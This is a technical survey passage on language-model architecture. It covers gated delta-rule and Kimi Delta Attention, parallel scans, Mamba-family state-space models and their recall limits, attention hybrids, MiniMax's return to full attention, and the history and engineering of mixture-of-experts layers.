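The delta rule corrects one association at a time, so it can't clear the memory quickly when a text changes subject. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, added a forget gate $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1, computed from the current token, much as Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins had done for the LSTM:

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + b_t\,(v_t - \alpha_t S_{t-1} k_t)\, k_t^\top$$

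A gate value near 0 clears the matrix, and a value of 1 gives the plain delta rule. Researchers tested this combination of gate and delta rule, called Gated DeltaNet, by hiding one item in a long text and having 1.3-billion-parameter models retrieve it. Mamba-2, in the middle column, has a forget gate but writes by plain addition.

| Hidden item and text length | Delta rule only | Forget gate only | Both |
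|---|---|---|---|
| Passcode in repetitive filler, 8,000 tokens | 98.8% | 30.4% | 91.8% |
| Number in ordinary prose, 4,000 tokens | 18.6% | 56.2% | 92.2% |
| Long random code in ordinary prose, 4,000 tokens | 22.4% | 4.6% | 27.6% |

When the filler is repetitive, it takes up little space in the memory, so forgetting can only do harm. Ordinary prose fills the memory with other associations, most of which the model needs to discard. Even the combination rarely retrieved the long code.

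Kimi Delta Attention has a separate forget gate for each entry of the key. If the memory from the example holds (10, 20) and the gates are 1 and 0.5, it becomes (10, 10). This halves Ben's stored age without changing Anna's, whereas a single gate of 0.5 would halve both. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) shows that the update reduces to Gated DeltaNet's when all the gates are equal.

Moonshot introduced this layer in Kimi Linear, the model on which it later based Kimi K3. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares the model with one that used full attention in every layer and another that used Gated DeltaNet. The new model scored 51.0 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, compared with 47.2 for full attention and 47.9 for Gated DeltaNet. According to Moonshot AI's project page, the new model was also about four times as fast as full attention on texts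 of 128,000 tokens, and at a million tokens it produced each new token 6.3 times faster.

The developers describe this as the first time a linear-attention model has beaten full attention in a fair comparison. But Kimi Linear keeps full attention in some layers, so the result is for a mixture of the two. The MMLU-Pro questions fit into 4,000 tokens and hardly test long memory. The lead of about three points over Gated DeltaNet is probably not typical, since later comparisons by other groups found that the two performed almost equally well.

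Both designs have nevertheless spread. *Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) lists the Qwen team among the users of Gated DeltaNet, and Upstage, Z.ai and inclusionAI among the adopters of Kimi Delta Attention. The update in these models combines an outer-product write from 1991, an error correction from 1960 and a forget gate from 2000. Someone could have combined the three from those papers alone, but could not have trained the result at scale without something like the block method.

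### Separate erasing and writing

In all of these designs, the single number $b_t$ controls two operations. If $b_t$ is 0.5 when Ben turns 21, the rule erases half of the 20 and writes half of the 21, which leaves 20.5. The network can't erase a value completely while writing only part of a new one. Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, replaced $b_t$ with an erase gate $e_t$, which has a number for each entry of the key, and a write gate $w_t$, which has one for each entry of the value. If $\bar S$ is the memory after forgetting and $\odot$ stands for multiplication entry by entry, the update is

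$$S_t = \bar S + \big(w_t \odot v_t - \bar S\,(e_t \odot k_t)\big)\, k_t^\top$$

In models with 1.3 billion parameters, the average score on language and reasoning tests rose from 52.3 with Kimi Delta Attention to 53.1. When several similar items were hidden in 4,000 tokens of text, retrieval improved more, from 28.0% to 37.8%. In models with 31.6 billion parameters and some full-attention layers, the overall average was 62.7, compared with 61.3 for Kimi Delta Attention.

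Hatamizadeh and colleagues also measured what the 1960 rule contributes by training a version with the same gates and number of parameters that added each new value without first subtracting the old one. Perplexity rose only modestly, from 15.90 to 16.28, and was still better than Kimi Delta Attention's 16.81. But the model's success rate at finding a long random code in 2,000 tokens fell by 17.7 percentage points. The error correction therefore matters much more for exact recall than for predicting ordinary text.

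Other changes let the memory compute more. If $b_t$ may go up to 2, the rule can overshoot. Writing the value 0 at Anna's key with $b_t = 2$ turns 10 into −10, and repeating the write restores 10, so the memory can record whether an event has happened an odd or even number of times. Siems and colleagues also let the forget gates be negative, so the update can rotate the memory and count in longer cycles. Of the models tested, theirs did best on such tasks when sequences were longer than those in training, but a version with 1.3 billion parameters did only about as well as Kimi Delta Attention in language modelling.

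Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues (2026), in *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention*, tried to reduce the interference that moved Anna's age from 10 to 14.8. A write under the ordinary delta rule disturbs every stored item whose key overlaps with the new one, while a write under their rule disturbs only those whose value overlaps too. They trained several designs with 1.5 billion parameters each. Gated DeltaNet, Kimi Delta Attention and Gated DeltaNet-2 averaged 57.7, 58.1 and 57.9 on general language tests, so the advantage Hatamizadeh and colleagues had found for separate gates almost disappeared when the models had no standard attention layers. The new rule scored 59.7, though its developers ran the comparison, as in the earlier work.

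However, it found the passcode hidden in 4,000 tokens of repetitive filler only 66% of the time, while Gated DeltaNet always found it. The limited size of the matrix still constrained every design. At 8,000 tokens, the length of the models' training texts, the best of the six purely recurrent models retrieved a long random code from ordinary prose only 20.4% of the time.

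## Linear recurrence and state-space models

The matrix memories in Kimi K3 belong to a larger family of recurrent layers in which each new state is a linear function of the previous one. Linearity matters most during training, where it removes the bottleneck that led researchers to replace recurrent networks with transformers.

### Why recurrent networks trained slowly

During training, the whole text is available from the start, so a transformer can process all positions at once. A classic recurrent network can't. Over three steps, its update is

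$$s_3 = f\big(W f(W f(W s_0 + U x_1) + U x_2) + U x_3\big)$$

Because $f$ is nonlinear, there is no general way to merge the nested functions into a simpler one, so the program has to finish computing $s_1$ before starting on $s_2$.

The LSTM has the same problem, although its cell update $s_t = f_t s_{t-1} + i_t g_t$ looks linear, because its gates depend on the network's previous output and therefore on $s_{t-1}$. If the gates depend only on the current input, as in some recent simplified LSTMs, the update is linear.

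### The parallel scan

The basic linear recurrence is

$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + b_t x_t$$

The products $u_t = b_t x_t$ don't depend on the state, so a processor can compute them all at once. Two consecutive steps then give

$$h_2 = a_2(a_1 h_0 + u_1) + u_2 = (a_2 a_1)\,h_0 + (a_2 u_1 + u_2)$$

The steps $(a_1, u_1)$ and $(a_2, u_2)$ together have the same form as a single step, so the program can merge them into $(a_2 a_1,\; a_2 u_1 + u_2)$ without knowing $h_0$. It can then combine merged steps in the same way.

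Suppose $h_0 = 0$ and the four steps are (1, 8), (0.5, 2), (1, 4) and (0.5, 1). Computed one at a time, the states are 8, then 0.5 × 8 + 2 = 6, then 6 + 4 = 10, then 0.5 × 10 + 1 = 6. A parallel scan needs only two rounds. In round 1 each step merges with the one before it, and in round 2 each result merges with the one two places back.

| Position | Original step | After round 1 | After round 2 |
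|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 8) | (1, 8) | (1, 8) |
| 2 | (0.5, 2) | (0.5, 6) | (0.5, 6) |
| 3 | (1, 4) | (0.5, 6) | (0.5, 10) |
| 4 | (0.5, 1) | (0.5, 3) | (0.25, 6) |

Since $h_0$ is zero, the second numbers in the last column are the four states. The merges within a round are independent, so they can run simultaneously. The reach doubles with every round, so $n$ tokens take about $\log_2 n$ rounds, which is 12 for 4,096 tokens and 20 for a million.

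Peter Kogge and Harold Stone published this way of solving recurrences in 1973, and Eric Martin and Chris Cundy applied a parallel scan to recurrent networks in 2017. If the state is a vector, $a_t$ becomes a matrix and every merge multiplies two matrices, which takes a lot of computation. Designers usually avoid the matrix products by giving each entry of the state its own multiplier.

### From control theory to Mamba

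Control engineers describe a system such as an aircraft by a hidden state $h$, an input $x$ and an output $y$:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = A h + B x, \qquad y = C h$$

In 1960 Kalman used a step-by-step version of the state-space equations to estimate a system's state from noisy measurements. A neural network has to learn the matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$, which an engineer using Kalman's method knew from physics.

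Michael Mozer came closer to the modern layer in 1989, with a network whose memory units each kept a decaying sum, $c_t = d\,c_{t-1} + f(\ldots)$, where $f$ depends only on the current input and the decay $d$ is a learned weight. Mozer used this linear loop to simplify training, because it multiplies the error signal by the same factor at each step back in time. A parallel scan could have computed his memory units too.

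Learned decays alone record a long history poorly. Albert Gu, Tri Dao and their colleagues addressed this in 2020 with HiPPO, a method for deriving $A$ mathematically. With their matrix, the state holds the coefficients of a polynomial that closely approximates the whole input so far. A few dozen coefficients can summarize thousands of measurements as a smooth curve. In 2021 Gu, Karan Goel and Christopher Ré built S4, a practical layer based on this matrix. They reported that replacing a random $A$ with HiPPO's raised accuracy from 60% to 98% on classifying images of handwritten digits read one pixel at a time. S4 was also the first model to do better than chance on a visual puzzle that takes 16,384 steps to read. HiPPO's matrix, which Kalman's and Mozer's papers did not provide, helped make this revival possible.

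S4 uses the same coefficients at every step, so it treats an important name and a filler word alike. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, note that early state-space models were generally strong on images and sound, while several attempts at language fell clearly short of transformers. Gu and Dao changed this in December 2023 with Mamba, which computes the step size $\Delta_t$ and the vectors $B_t$ and $C_t$ from the current token. The coefficients of its recurrence are

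$$a_t = e^{\Delta_t A}, \qquad b_t = \Delta_t B_t$$

and its output is the dot product of $C_t$ and the state $h_t$.

If $A = -1$, a step size of 0.01 keeps 99% of the old state and adds almost none of the new content. A step size of 3 keeps only 5% of the old state and adds the new content multiplied by three. $\Delta_t$ therefore acts as both a forget gate and an input gate.

In 2024 Dao and Gu reduced $A$ to a single number per attention-like head. In the notation used for fast weights, the result, Mamba-2, is

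$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + \gamma_t\, x_t B_t^\top, \qquad y_t = S_t C_t$$

where $\alpha_t = e^{\Delta_t A}$ and $\gamma_t = \Delta_t$. With $B_t$ as the key, $x_t$ as the value and $C_t$ as the query, this is linear attention plus a forget gate. Two lines of work that started from control theory and from attention had reached nearly the same formula. The new form also allowed Dao and Gu to process text in blocks with ordinary matrix multiplication, which suits graphics processors better than Mamba's scan. When Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, trained both designs with 8 billion parameters, Mamba was almost three times slower.

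The simplification left Mamba-2 unable to track whether a count is odd or even, which some delta-rule models can do. Its multiplier $\alpha_t$ is always positive, so it can't flip the sign of its state, and it does no better than guessing on long strings of 0s and 1s. Mamba-3 solves the problem with complex numbers, which can rotate the state by half a turn for every 1 in the string.

Mamba-3 also mixes the previous input into each write to its state, a refinement taken from methods for solving differential equations numerically. It can also write several inputs at once, which uses hardware that would otherwise be idle. While generating text, Mamba does about 2.5 calculations per byte of data it moves, whereas Nvidia's H100 processor can do around 295 when multiplying matrices. Lahoti and colleagues say that all three changes follow naturally from the state-space view and would be harder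 to find from linear attention, so the old theory was useful well after the revival had begun.

At 1.5 billion parameters, the strongest version of Mamba-3 averaged 57.6% on standard language tests, compared with 55.8% for Gated DeltaNet, 55.7% for Mamba-2 and 55.4% for a transformer. The ranking is unsettled because Hatamizadeh and colleagues found that their own Gated DeltaNet-2 outperformed Mamba-3.

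### What a fixed-size state fails to recall

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved a limit on copying. A state of $m$ bits has $2^m$ possible values, and each value leads to one output. There are $D^L$ different strings of $L$ tokens from a vocabulary of $D$. If all strings are equally likely, the share that a model can copy correctly is therefore at most

$$\frac{2^m}{D^L}$$

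A recurrent model with a fixed-size state fails to copy almost all strings that contain a few more bits than the state. A transformer avoids this limit because its memory grows with the length of the text.

The bound is loose for real models. Jelassi and colleagues estimate that a state of 1,000 32-bit numbers could hold at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. So they also trained models of about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of up to 300 letters. Transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best recurrent model. When the models were trained on strings of up to 50 letters, Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the test strings got longer, while the transformers' accuracy declined gradually.

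Attention can do this kind of recall by lookup. *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, a state-space paper from 2022, sketches a solution with two layers. The first layer attaches to every token a copy of the token before it. The second layer searches for a place where the attached copy matches the current token and returns the token found there. If "4471" followed "Ada" earlier in the text, the next "Ada" retrieves "4471".

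Waleffe and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, tested models' recall by giving them a phone book and asking for one person's number. The transformer was nearly always right with phone books of up to 4,096 tokens, the length of its training texts. Mamba and Mamba-2 began to make mistakes beyond about 500 tokens. Their wrong answers tended to have several correct digits in the correct places, which the researchers call "fuzzy memory". Training Mamba-2 on three times as much text did not fix the problem.

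The size of the state alone can't explain these failures. Judging by the published dimensions, the state of this Mamba-2 model contains about 59 million numbers, and a few thousand would be enough to encode the longest phone book. To look for other causes, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, gave the name to look up before the phone book, so that the model had to remember only one phone number. Accuracy still fell as the list grew. But when they put the word "target" in front of the right entry, accuracy on long lists more than doubled in NVIDIA's model.

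They traced the difference to the step size $\Delta_t$. Without changing the text, they increased it at the digits of the right number and recall became nearly perfect; when they decreased it, recall almost disappeared. Their measurements of the layers suggest why the model doesn't set the step size properly by itself. It took nearly ten layers for a token's vector to show clearly whether its entry matched the name, and several more for the gates to reflect this. Many of the writes that mattered for recall had already happened by then. Better designs or training might therefore recover some of the lost accuracy without a larger state, though the limit that Jelassi and colleagues proved would remain.

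The weakness also appears in ordinary prose. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) compared four fixed-state models with softmax attention on rare word pairs that occur twice in a text. When the first occurrence was at least 512 tokens back and the same token preceded both, the fixed-state models' loss was 0.52 to 0.85 higher than softmax attention's, which corresponds to giving the correct token a probability 1.7 to 2.3 times lower. When the preceding tokens differed, the gap was at most 0.20. Average perplexity can hide this difference because most tokens don't require exact long-range recall.

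### Hybrids in current models

A few attention layers restore most of the missing recall. Waleffe and colleagues built a model with 24 Mamba-2 layers, 4 attention layers and 28 feed-forward layers. It beat a comparable transformer on all 12 standard tests, by an average of 2.65 points, and they predicted that it would generate long texts up to eight times faster. A version trained further on longer texts looked up entries perfectly in phone books of more than 150,000 tokens.

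Lahoti and colleagues found the same pattern in a test of extracting facts from web pages. The basic version of Mamba-3 scored 28.5%, the transformer scored 48.9%, and a hybrid with one attention layer for every five Mamba-3 layers scored 58.5%. Lahoti and colleagues expect linear layers to be used mostly in such hybrids, and the models in use support this prediction. The counts below come from Raschka.

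| Model | Recurrent layers | Attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next, 80 billion parameters | 36 (Gated DeltaNet) | 12 |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 45 (Gated DeltaNet) | 15 |
| Kimi K3 | 69 (Kimi Delta Attention) | 24 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 23 (Mamba-2) | 6 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 40 (Mamba-2) | 8 |

Alibaba develops the Qwen models and NVIDIA the Nemotron models. Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5* (2026) describes the larger Qwen model as validating, at production scale, the layout that Qwen3-Next introduced. Ling 2.5, another Chinese model, has a higher ratio of recurrent to attention layers, at seven to one. Its developers report 3.5 times the throughput of Kimi K2 on texts of 32,000 tokens. Raschka warns against attributing such figures to the layer mix, because the models compared also differ in their other components and their software.

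### MiniMax's return to full attention

The Chinese company MiniMax abandoned its hybrid design in 2025. Its Text-01 and M1 models, released earlier that year, used full attention in one layer out of eight and Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention, in the rest. M2, released in October, uses full attention in every layer.

*Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, by Sun, the head of M2's pre-training, explains the decision. The hybrid was meant to save computing, and on the benchmarks of the time, such as MMLU and BBH, it had looked as good as full attention. But at a larger scale it was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which requires connecting several facts in a chain. The team devised a measure of this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention. They still didn't know whether the measure would predict real performance in an even bigger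 model, or what other weaknesses they had missed, and finding out would have taken a great deal of computing.

Sun also gives practical reasons. Linear attention is more sensitive to rounding, so its state is harder to store in a compact number format. Services save work by reusing stored results when many requests begin with the same text. This is simple when each token has a separate record, but a recurrent state blends the tokens, so the software must save copies of the state at suitable points. Speculative decoding, in which a quick method drafts several tokens and the main model checks them, poses a similar problem because the software must restore an earlier state if the model rejects a draft. Sun considers all of these problems solvable and estimates that, in theory, linear attention becomes more efficient at a length of only a few thousand tokens.

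Some readers took MiniMax's post as proof that efficient attention had failed, but tscholak (2025), whose team was building hybrids, objected in *Trouble in LA LA Land* that MiniMax had not claimed this. Moonshot reported favourable results for Kimi Linear in the same month. Kimi Linear's delta layers can correct what they have stored, which Lightning Attention can't, and it has about twice the proportion of attention layers that MiniMax's early hybrid had. MiniMax's experience is therefore stronger evidence against that hybrid than against the whole approach. The hybrid may also have been workable, since Ling 2.5 uses Lightning Attention in the same proportion.

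MiniMax kept full attention in all 62 layers up to M2.7, according to SemiAnalysis. In May 2026 it previewed a sparse attention method, which saves computation without going back to recurrence. Observers expected to see it in MiniMax's next model, M3. Hugging Face's *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026) reports a claimed 15.6-fold speed-up in generating text at a length of a million tokens. Kimi K3.1 Pro also uses sparse attention. The revival of linear recurrence is thus only partial. Several large models use it in most of their sequence layers, but all of them still rely on attention to look up individual tokens.

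## Mixture of experts

The combination of experts and a gate dates to a 1991 system that learned to tell vowels apart with at most eight experts. Its purpose was to speed up learning, whereas laboratories now use experts to enlarge a model without adding much arithmetic per token. In Kimi K3, almost all of the weights are in the routed experts rather than the attention and recurrent layers.

### Interference and the gate

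*Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) addressed interference between subtasks learned by a single network. When a network learns several subtasks by backpropagation, training on an example of one changes weights that the others depend on, which makes learning slow and generalisation poor.

Separate small networks, the experts, can each specialise without disturbing the rest. Another network, the gate, receives the same input and scores each expert, and a softmax turns the scores into weights $p_i$. John Hampshire and Alex Waibel had described a similar system in 1989, but they assigned each expert its subtask in advance. Jacobs and colleagues wanted the system to find a useful division of the task by itself.

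### From cooperation to competition

An earlier version had trained the experts on the error of their blended output. If $y$ is the correct answer and $o_i$ is the output of expert $i$, this error is

$$E = \Big|\, y - \sum_i p_i\, o_i \Big|^2$$

Suppose the correct answer is 10, and two experts with equal gate weights output 4 and 16. Their average is 10, so the error is zero and neither expert changes, although each is wrong by 6. When training uses the error of the combined output, each expert learns to cancel the error the others leave. Changing one expert therefore changes the target for all the others, and the system tends to use many experts for each input.

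Jacobs and colleagues instead treated the gate's weights as probabilities of choosing a single expert, and took the average error of that choice:

$$E = \sum_i p_i\, |y - o_i|^2$$

The error in the example is now 36, and each expert has to produce the whole answer. Training also raises the gate's weight for any expert that does better than average and lowers it for the others, so the system tends to settle on one expert per input.

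A third version worked better still, and they used it in their experiments:

$$E = -\log \sum_i p_i\, e^{-\frac{1}{2}|y - o_i|^2}$$

The third formula changes which expert learns fastest. Suppose two experts have equal gate weights and errors of 1 and 3. Under the second formula, the correction is proportional to the error, so the worse expert moves towards the correct answer three times as fast as the better one. The third formula also weights each correction by how well the expert fits compared with the others, so the better expert moves about 18 times as fast as the worse one. Small early differences between experts then grow into specialisation.

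### The vowel experiment

The data came from 75 men, women and children pronouncing four vowels. For each recording, the systems received only the frequencies of the first two formants, which are resonances of the vocal tract. Jacobs and colleagues trained on 50 speakers and tested on the other 25. Each expert could only separate vowels with a single straight line. They compared mixtures of four and eight experts with ordinary networks that had roughly the same number of weights, and trained each design 25 times, stopping each run at a fixed error.

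| System | Correct on test speakers | Average passes through the training data |
|---|---|---|
| 4 experts | 90% | 1,124 |
| 8 experts | 90% | 1,083 |
| Ordinary network, 6 hidden units | 90% | 2,209 |
| Ordinary network, 12 hidden units | 90% | 2,435 |

The mixtures learned in about half as many training passes but were no more accurate. A small recent re-run by cybertronai, *Vowel discrimination via adaptive mixtures of local experts*, did not reproduce the speed-up.

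Mixtures did improve accuracy on a harder version with ten vowels. Nowlan and Hinton (1991), in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, reported that mixtures misclassified 15.1% of recordings from new speakers, compared with 23.3% for single networks that used the same two formants. The experts' specialities were also interpretable. One expert always handled the four front vowels, which speakers produce with the tongue pushed forward. When the gate instead received the speaker's identity, the experts divided up the speakers. In a typical run, one handled 84% of the men and another 87% of the children.

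The 1991 system did not reduce computation, because it ran every expert on every input and then combined their answers. In one test, however, Nowlan and Hinton used three sample vowels from each unfamiliar speaker to choose one expert, then used only that expert for the speaker's other 17 recordings. They did this to adapt to the speaker's voice, and did not propose it as a way to run a larger network.

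In every run with four or eight experts, Jacobs and colleagues also found that all but two or three ended up idle, with gate weights of practically zero. This did no harm in a tiny system, and Nowlan and Hinton thought the loss of surplus experts partly explained why mixtures generalised well. But a large model whose experts went idle like this would waste most of its memory.

In 1994 Jordan and Jacobs arranged the gates in a tree, with one gate choosing between branches and further gates choosing between the experts on each branch. They trained the tree with expectation–maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between estimating which expert is responsible for each example and refitting the experts accordingly. On a simulated robot arm, this method reached nearly the same error as backpropagation in 35 passes through the data instead of 5,500, although the tree still had to compute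 every expert.

### Running only a few experts

David Eigen, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and Ilya Sutskever turned the mixture from a complete system into a layer in 2013. Their deep network contained several such layers, each with its own gate, but it also ran all the experts. In 2017 Noam Shazeer and his colleagues at Google kept only the experts with the $K$ highest scores and skipped the rest. If $T$ is the set of chosen experts, $s_i$ are the gate's scores and $h$ is the token's vector, the layer computes

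$$\text{output} = \sum_{i \in T} p_i\, E_i(h), \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in T} e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and $K = 2$. The layer runs only the first two and weights their outputs by 0.73 and 0.27. It would still run only two if it had 4,000 experts.

Shazeer and colleagues put a mixture-of-experts layer between the LSTM layers of a language model. With 4,096 experts, the model had 24% lower perplexity than models without experts that did the same amount of arithmetic per word. Their largest network had 137 billion weights, at a time when large language models rarely had more than a few billion.

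A theoretical result helps explain why skipping most of the experts loses so little. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts*, studied experts that each return the same number whatever the input. A fixed average of such experts is also constant. But if a gate chooses $K$ of them according to the input, the system can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, given enough experts. With two inputs and $K = 1$, their bound on the worst-case error falls by half with 4 experts and by three quarters with 16. The bound is of little use for language models, because halving it takes $2^d$ times as many experts for $d$ inputs, and a token's vector has thousands of entries.

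The 2017 layer blends the outputs of its chosen experts, like the cooperative system that Jacobs and colleagues had rejected. Current language models do not use the competitive error function that was the 1991 paper's main new idea. The whole network learns from its next-token error, and selecting only $K$ experts limits how many can work on the same token. These models keep the separate experts and the softmax gate from the 1991 paper.

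### Keeping all the experts in use

Selecting only a few experts makes the idle-expert problem worse, because an expert isn't trained on tokens for which the gate skips it. Experts with a slight early advantage get more tokens, improve faster and are then sent even more. Researchers call this expert collapse. When Shazeer and colleagues trained a model without any countermeasure, its busiest expert handled almost 18 times the average load, and perplexity was 39.8. With penalties for uneven use, the busiest expert handled about 1.1 times the average and perplexity fell to 35.6. They also added random noise to the gate's scores so that it would vary which experts it selected.

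William Fedus, Barret Zoph and Shazeer used a simpler penalty in the Switch Transformer of 2021. With $N$ experts, it is proportional to

$$N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\, P_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average probability that the gate gives it. With four equally used experts, the sum is 1. If the gate sends every token to the same expert with certainty, the sum is 4. The fraction $f_i$ changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't optimize it directly. But $P_i$ changes smoothly, so training can lower the penalty by reducing the probabilities of overused experts.

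The Switch Transformer uses only one expert per token, which requires a small change to the formula. If the softmax covers only the chosen expert, that expert's weight is always 1, and the gate gets no signal about whether the choice was good. The Switch Transformer therefore calculates the softmax over all the experts and uses the chosen expert's probability as its weight. In training on the same hardware, a small version reached a given quality about seven times faster than a dense model that does the same amount of arithmetic per token.

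### Spreading experts over many chips

A chip multiplies matrices efficiently only when many tokens share the same weights. With 1,000 tokens, 896 experts and 16 experts per token, the average expert gets about 18 tokens. Shazeer and colleagues solved this by dividing the experts among processors and pooling the tokens from every processor. Each processor sends its tokens to the processors that hold their experts and gets the results back.

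Dmitry Lepikhin and his colleagues at Google extended the method to transformers in 2020 with GShard, which also automatically divided a model among chips. They trained a translation model with 600 billion weights on 2,048 chips in four days. Each of the model's expert layers had 2,048 experts, and each token used at most two of them.

The chips run in step, so one popular expert can hold up all the others. GShard and the Switch Transformer therefore limit the number of tokens that each expert accepts:

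$$\text{capacity} = \text{capacity factor} \times \frac{\text{tokens in the batch}}{\text{number of experts}}$$

If a router sends each of 1,024 tokens to one of 8 experts, a capacity factor of 1.25 limits each expert to 160 tokens. If the router assigns 200 tokens to the same expert, 40 of them skip it, and the residual connection carries their vectors unchanged to the next layer. A higher limit skips fewer tokens but reserves more computation that may go unused. The largest Switch Transformer had 1.6 trillion weights.

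### Total and active weights

Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral released in December 2023, is small enough to work through by hand. It has 32 layers, each with 8 experts, and uses 2 experts per token. An expert consists of three weight tables of 4,096 × 14,336 numbers:

$$3 \times 4{,}096 \times 14{,}336 \approx 176 \text{ million weights}$$

All the experts together have 176 million × 8 × 32 ≈ 45.1 billion weights. Processing one token uses 176 million × 2 × 32 ≈ 11.3 billion of them. The attention layers, embeddings and other parts add about 1.6 billion to each figure, for a total of 46.7 billion weights, of which 12.9 billion are active for each token.

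Each token therefore takes about as much arithmetic as it would in a 13-billion-parameter model. The model must still keep all 47 billion parameters in memory, because the next token may be routed to any of the experts.

| Model | Year | Routed experts per layer | Used per token | Total weights | Active weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2023 | 8 | 2 | 46.7 billion | 12.9 billion |
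| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 256 | 8 | 671 billion | 37 billion |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 384 | 8 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 896 | 16 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |

The figures for Kimi K2 come from *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026).

### DeepSeek's small experts

The change from 8 large experts to hundreds of small ones followed a design called DeepSeekMoE, which Damai Dai and colleagues at DeepSeek published in January 2024. A layer with 16 experts that uses 2 per token has 120 possible pairs. Cutting each expert into four gives 64 experts, and the layer can use 8 of them with the same amount of arithmetic. This raises the number of possible combinations to about 4.4 billion, so the layer can tailor its computation to each token much more closely.

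DeepSeekMoE also has shared experts, which process every token. Without them, many routed experts would have to learn the same common material, such as basic grammar. In a mathematical analysis, He and colleagues similarly conclude that routed experts face a simpler learning problem once shared experts have captured the common structure. Dai and colleagues switched off the shared expert in a 2-billion-parameter model and used one more routed expert instead. The model's loss rose from 1.808 to 2.414, so the routed experts could not simply replace the shared one.

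DeepSeek then changed the balancing method. A penalty for uneven use can pull the weights in a different direction from the next-token error, so a strong penalty makes the model worse and a weak one leaves the load uneven. The new method adds a bias to each expert's score. After every training step, the software lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones by a small fixed amount. The biases affect which experts the layer chooses, but not how much weight their outputs get.

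In the earlier example with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, suppose the second expert is overloaded and has a bias of −0.6, while the third is underused and has a bias of +0.6. Their adjusted scores are 0.4 and 0.6, so the layer now picks the first and third experts. It still calculates the weights from the original scores of 2 and 0, which gives 0.88 and 0.12. DeepSeek-V3 uses this method, along with a very small penalty for imbalance within a single text.

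### What the experts specialise in

Studies of trained models have mostly found that experts have narrower or less recognisable specialities than the subjects, such as law or chemistry, that the word "expert" suggests. In a translation model from 2017, Shazeer and colleagues found one expert that handled words about research and innovation, another for words about speed, and a third for the article "a" in phrases such as "plays a central role". In 2022, Zoph and colleagues at Google found experts for punctuation, proper names and numbers, but only in the part of the model that reads the input. They saw little specialisation in the part that writes the output, and their multilingual model did not assign languages to different experts.

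Mistral's researchers looked for subject specialists in Mixtral by comparing the experts used for different kinds of text. The experts were used in very similar proportions for scientific preprints, biomedical abstracts and philosophy papers, and in slightly different proportions only for a set of synthetic mathematics problems. The choice of expert seemed to depend more on the text's form than its subject. For example, a single expert often processed all the tokens of the word "self" in Python code, and the same was true of "Question" in English text. Neighbouring tokens also often shared an expert.

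Smaller experts may specialise more. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that in OLMoE, a 2024 model with 64 experts per layer, some experts were much more active than average on scientific papers or computer code, though the division was far less clear than the one between front and back vowels.

The difference has several plausible causes. In 1991 Nowlan and Hinton found that the gate's input strongly influenced how a mixture divided its task, and they could give the gate the speaker's identity directly. A gate in a language model receives a vector that mixes grammar, meaning and position, and it selects experts again for every token in every layer. Balancing also spreads the work more evenly than dividing it by the subjects in the training text would. Kimi K3 has about 82,000 routed experts, so most of them are unlikely to correspond to subtasks that people have names for.

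### LatentMoE and the current models

According to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, most large open-weight models now follow broadly the same design: each token goes to several fine-grained experts, a balancing method spreads the load, and some models add shared experts. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4 use expert layers, as does Inkling, a Thinking Machines Lab model that Raschka lists at 975 billion parameters. *LatentMoE*, an NVIDIA paper by Elango, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), says that many leading proprietary models use them too.

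Elango and colleagues argue that mixture-of-experts layers now spend more time moving data than doing arithmetic. They analysed Qwen3-235B, which has 128 experts per layer and uses 8 per token, on 64 of NVIDIA's GB200 processors. An expert needs about 1,400 tokens at once to keep its chip fully busy, or nearly 23,000 across the system. With fewer tokens, the chip is mostly idle while weights load from memory. With enough tokens, sending them between chips takes about nine times as long as the experts' calculations.

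Their design compresses each token's vector before sending it to the experts. If $W_{\text{down}}$ shrinks the vector from $d$ to $\ell$ numbers and $W_{\text{up}}$ expands the combined result again, the routed part of the layer is

$$\text{output} = W_{\text{up}} \sum_{i \in T} p_i\, E_i(W_{\text{down}}\, h)$$

The gate and the shared experts still use the full vector. With $\ell = d/4$, each routed expert has a quarter of the weights and each message between chips is a quarter as long. The model can therefore have four times as many routed experts, with four times as many active, while keeping the total weights and communication about the same. In smaller test models, compression by more than a factor of four began to reduce quality.

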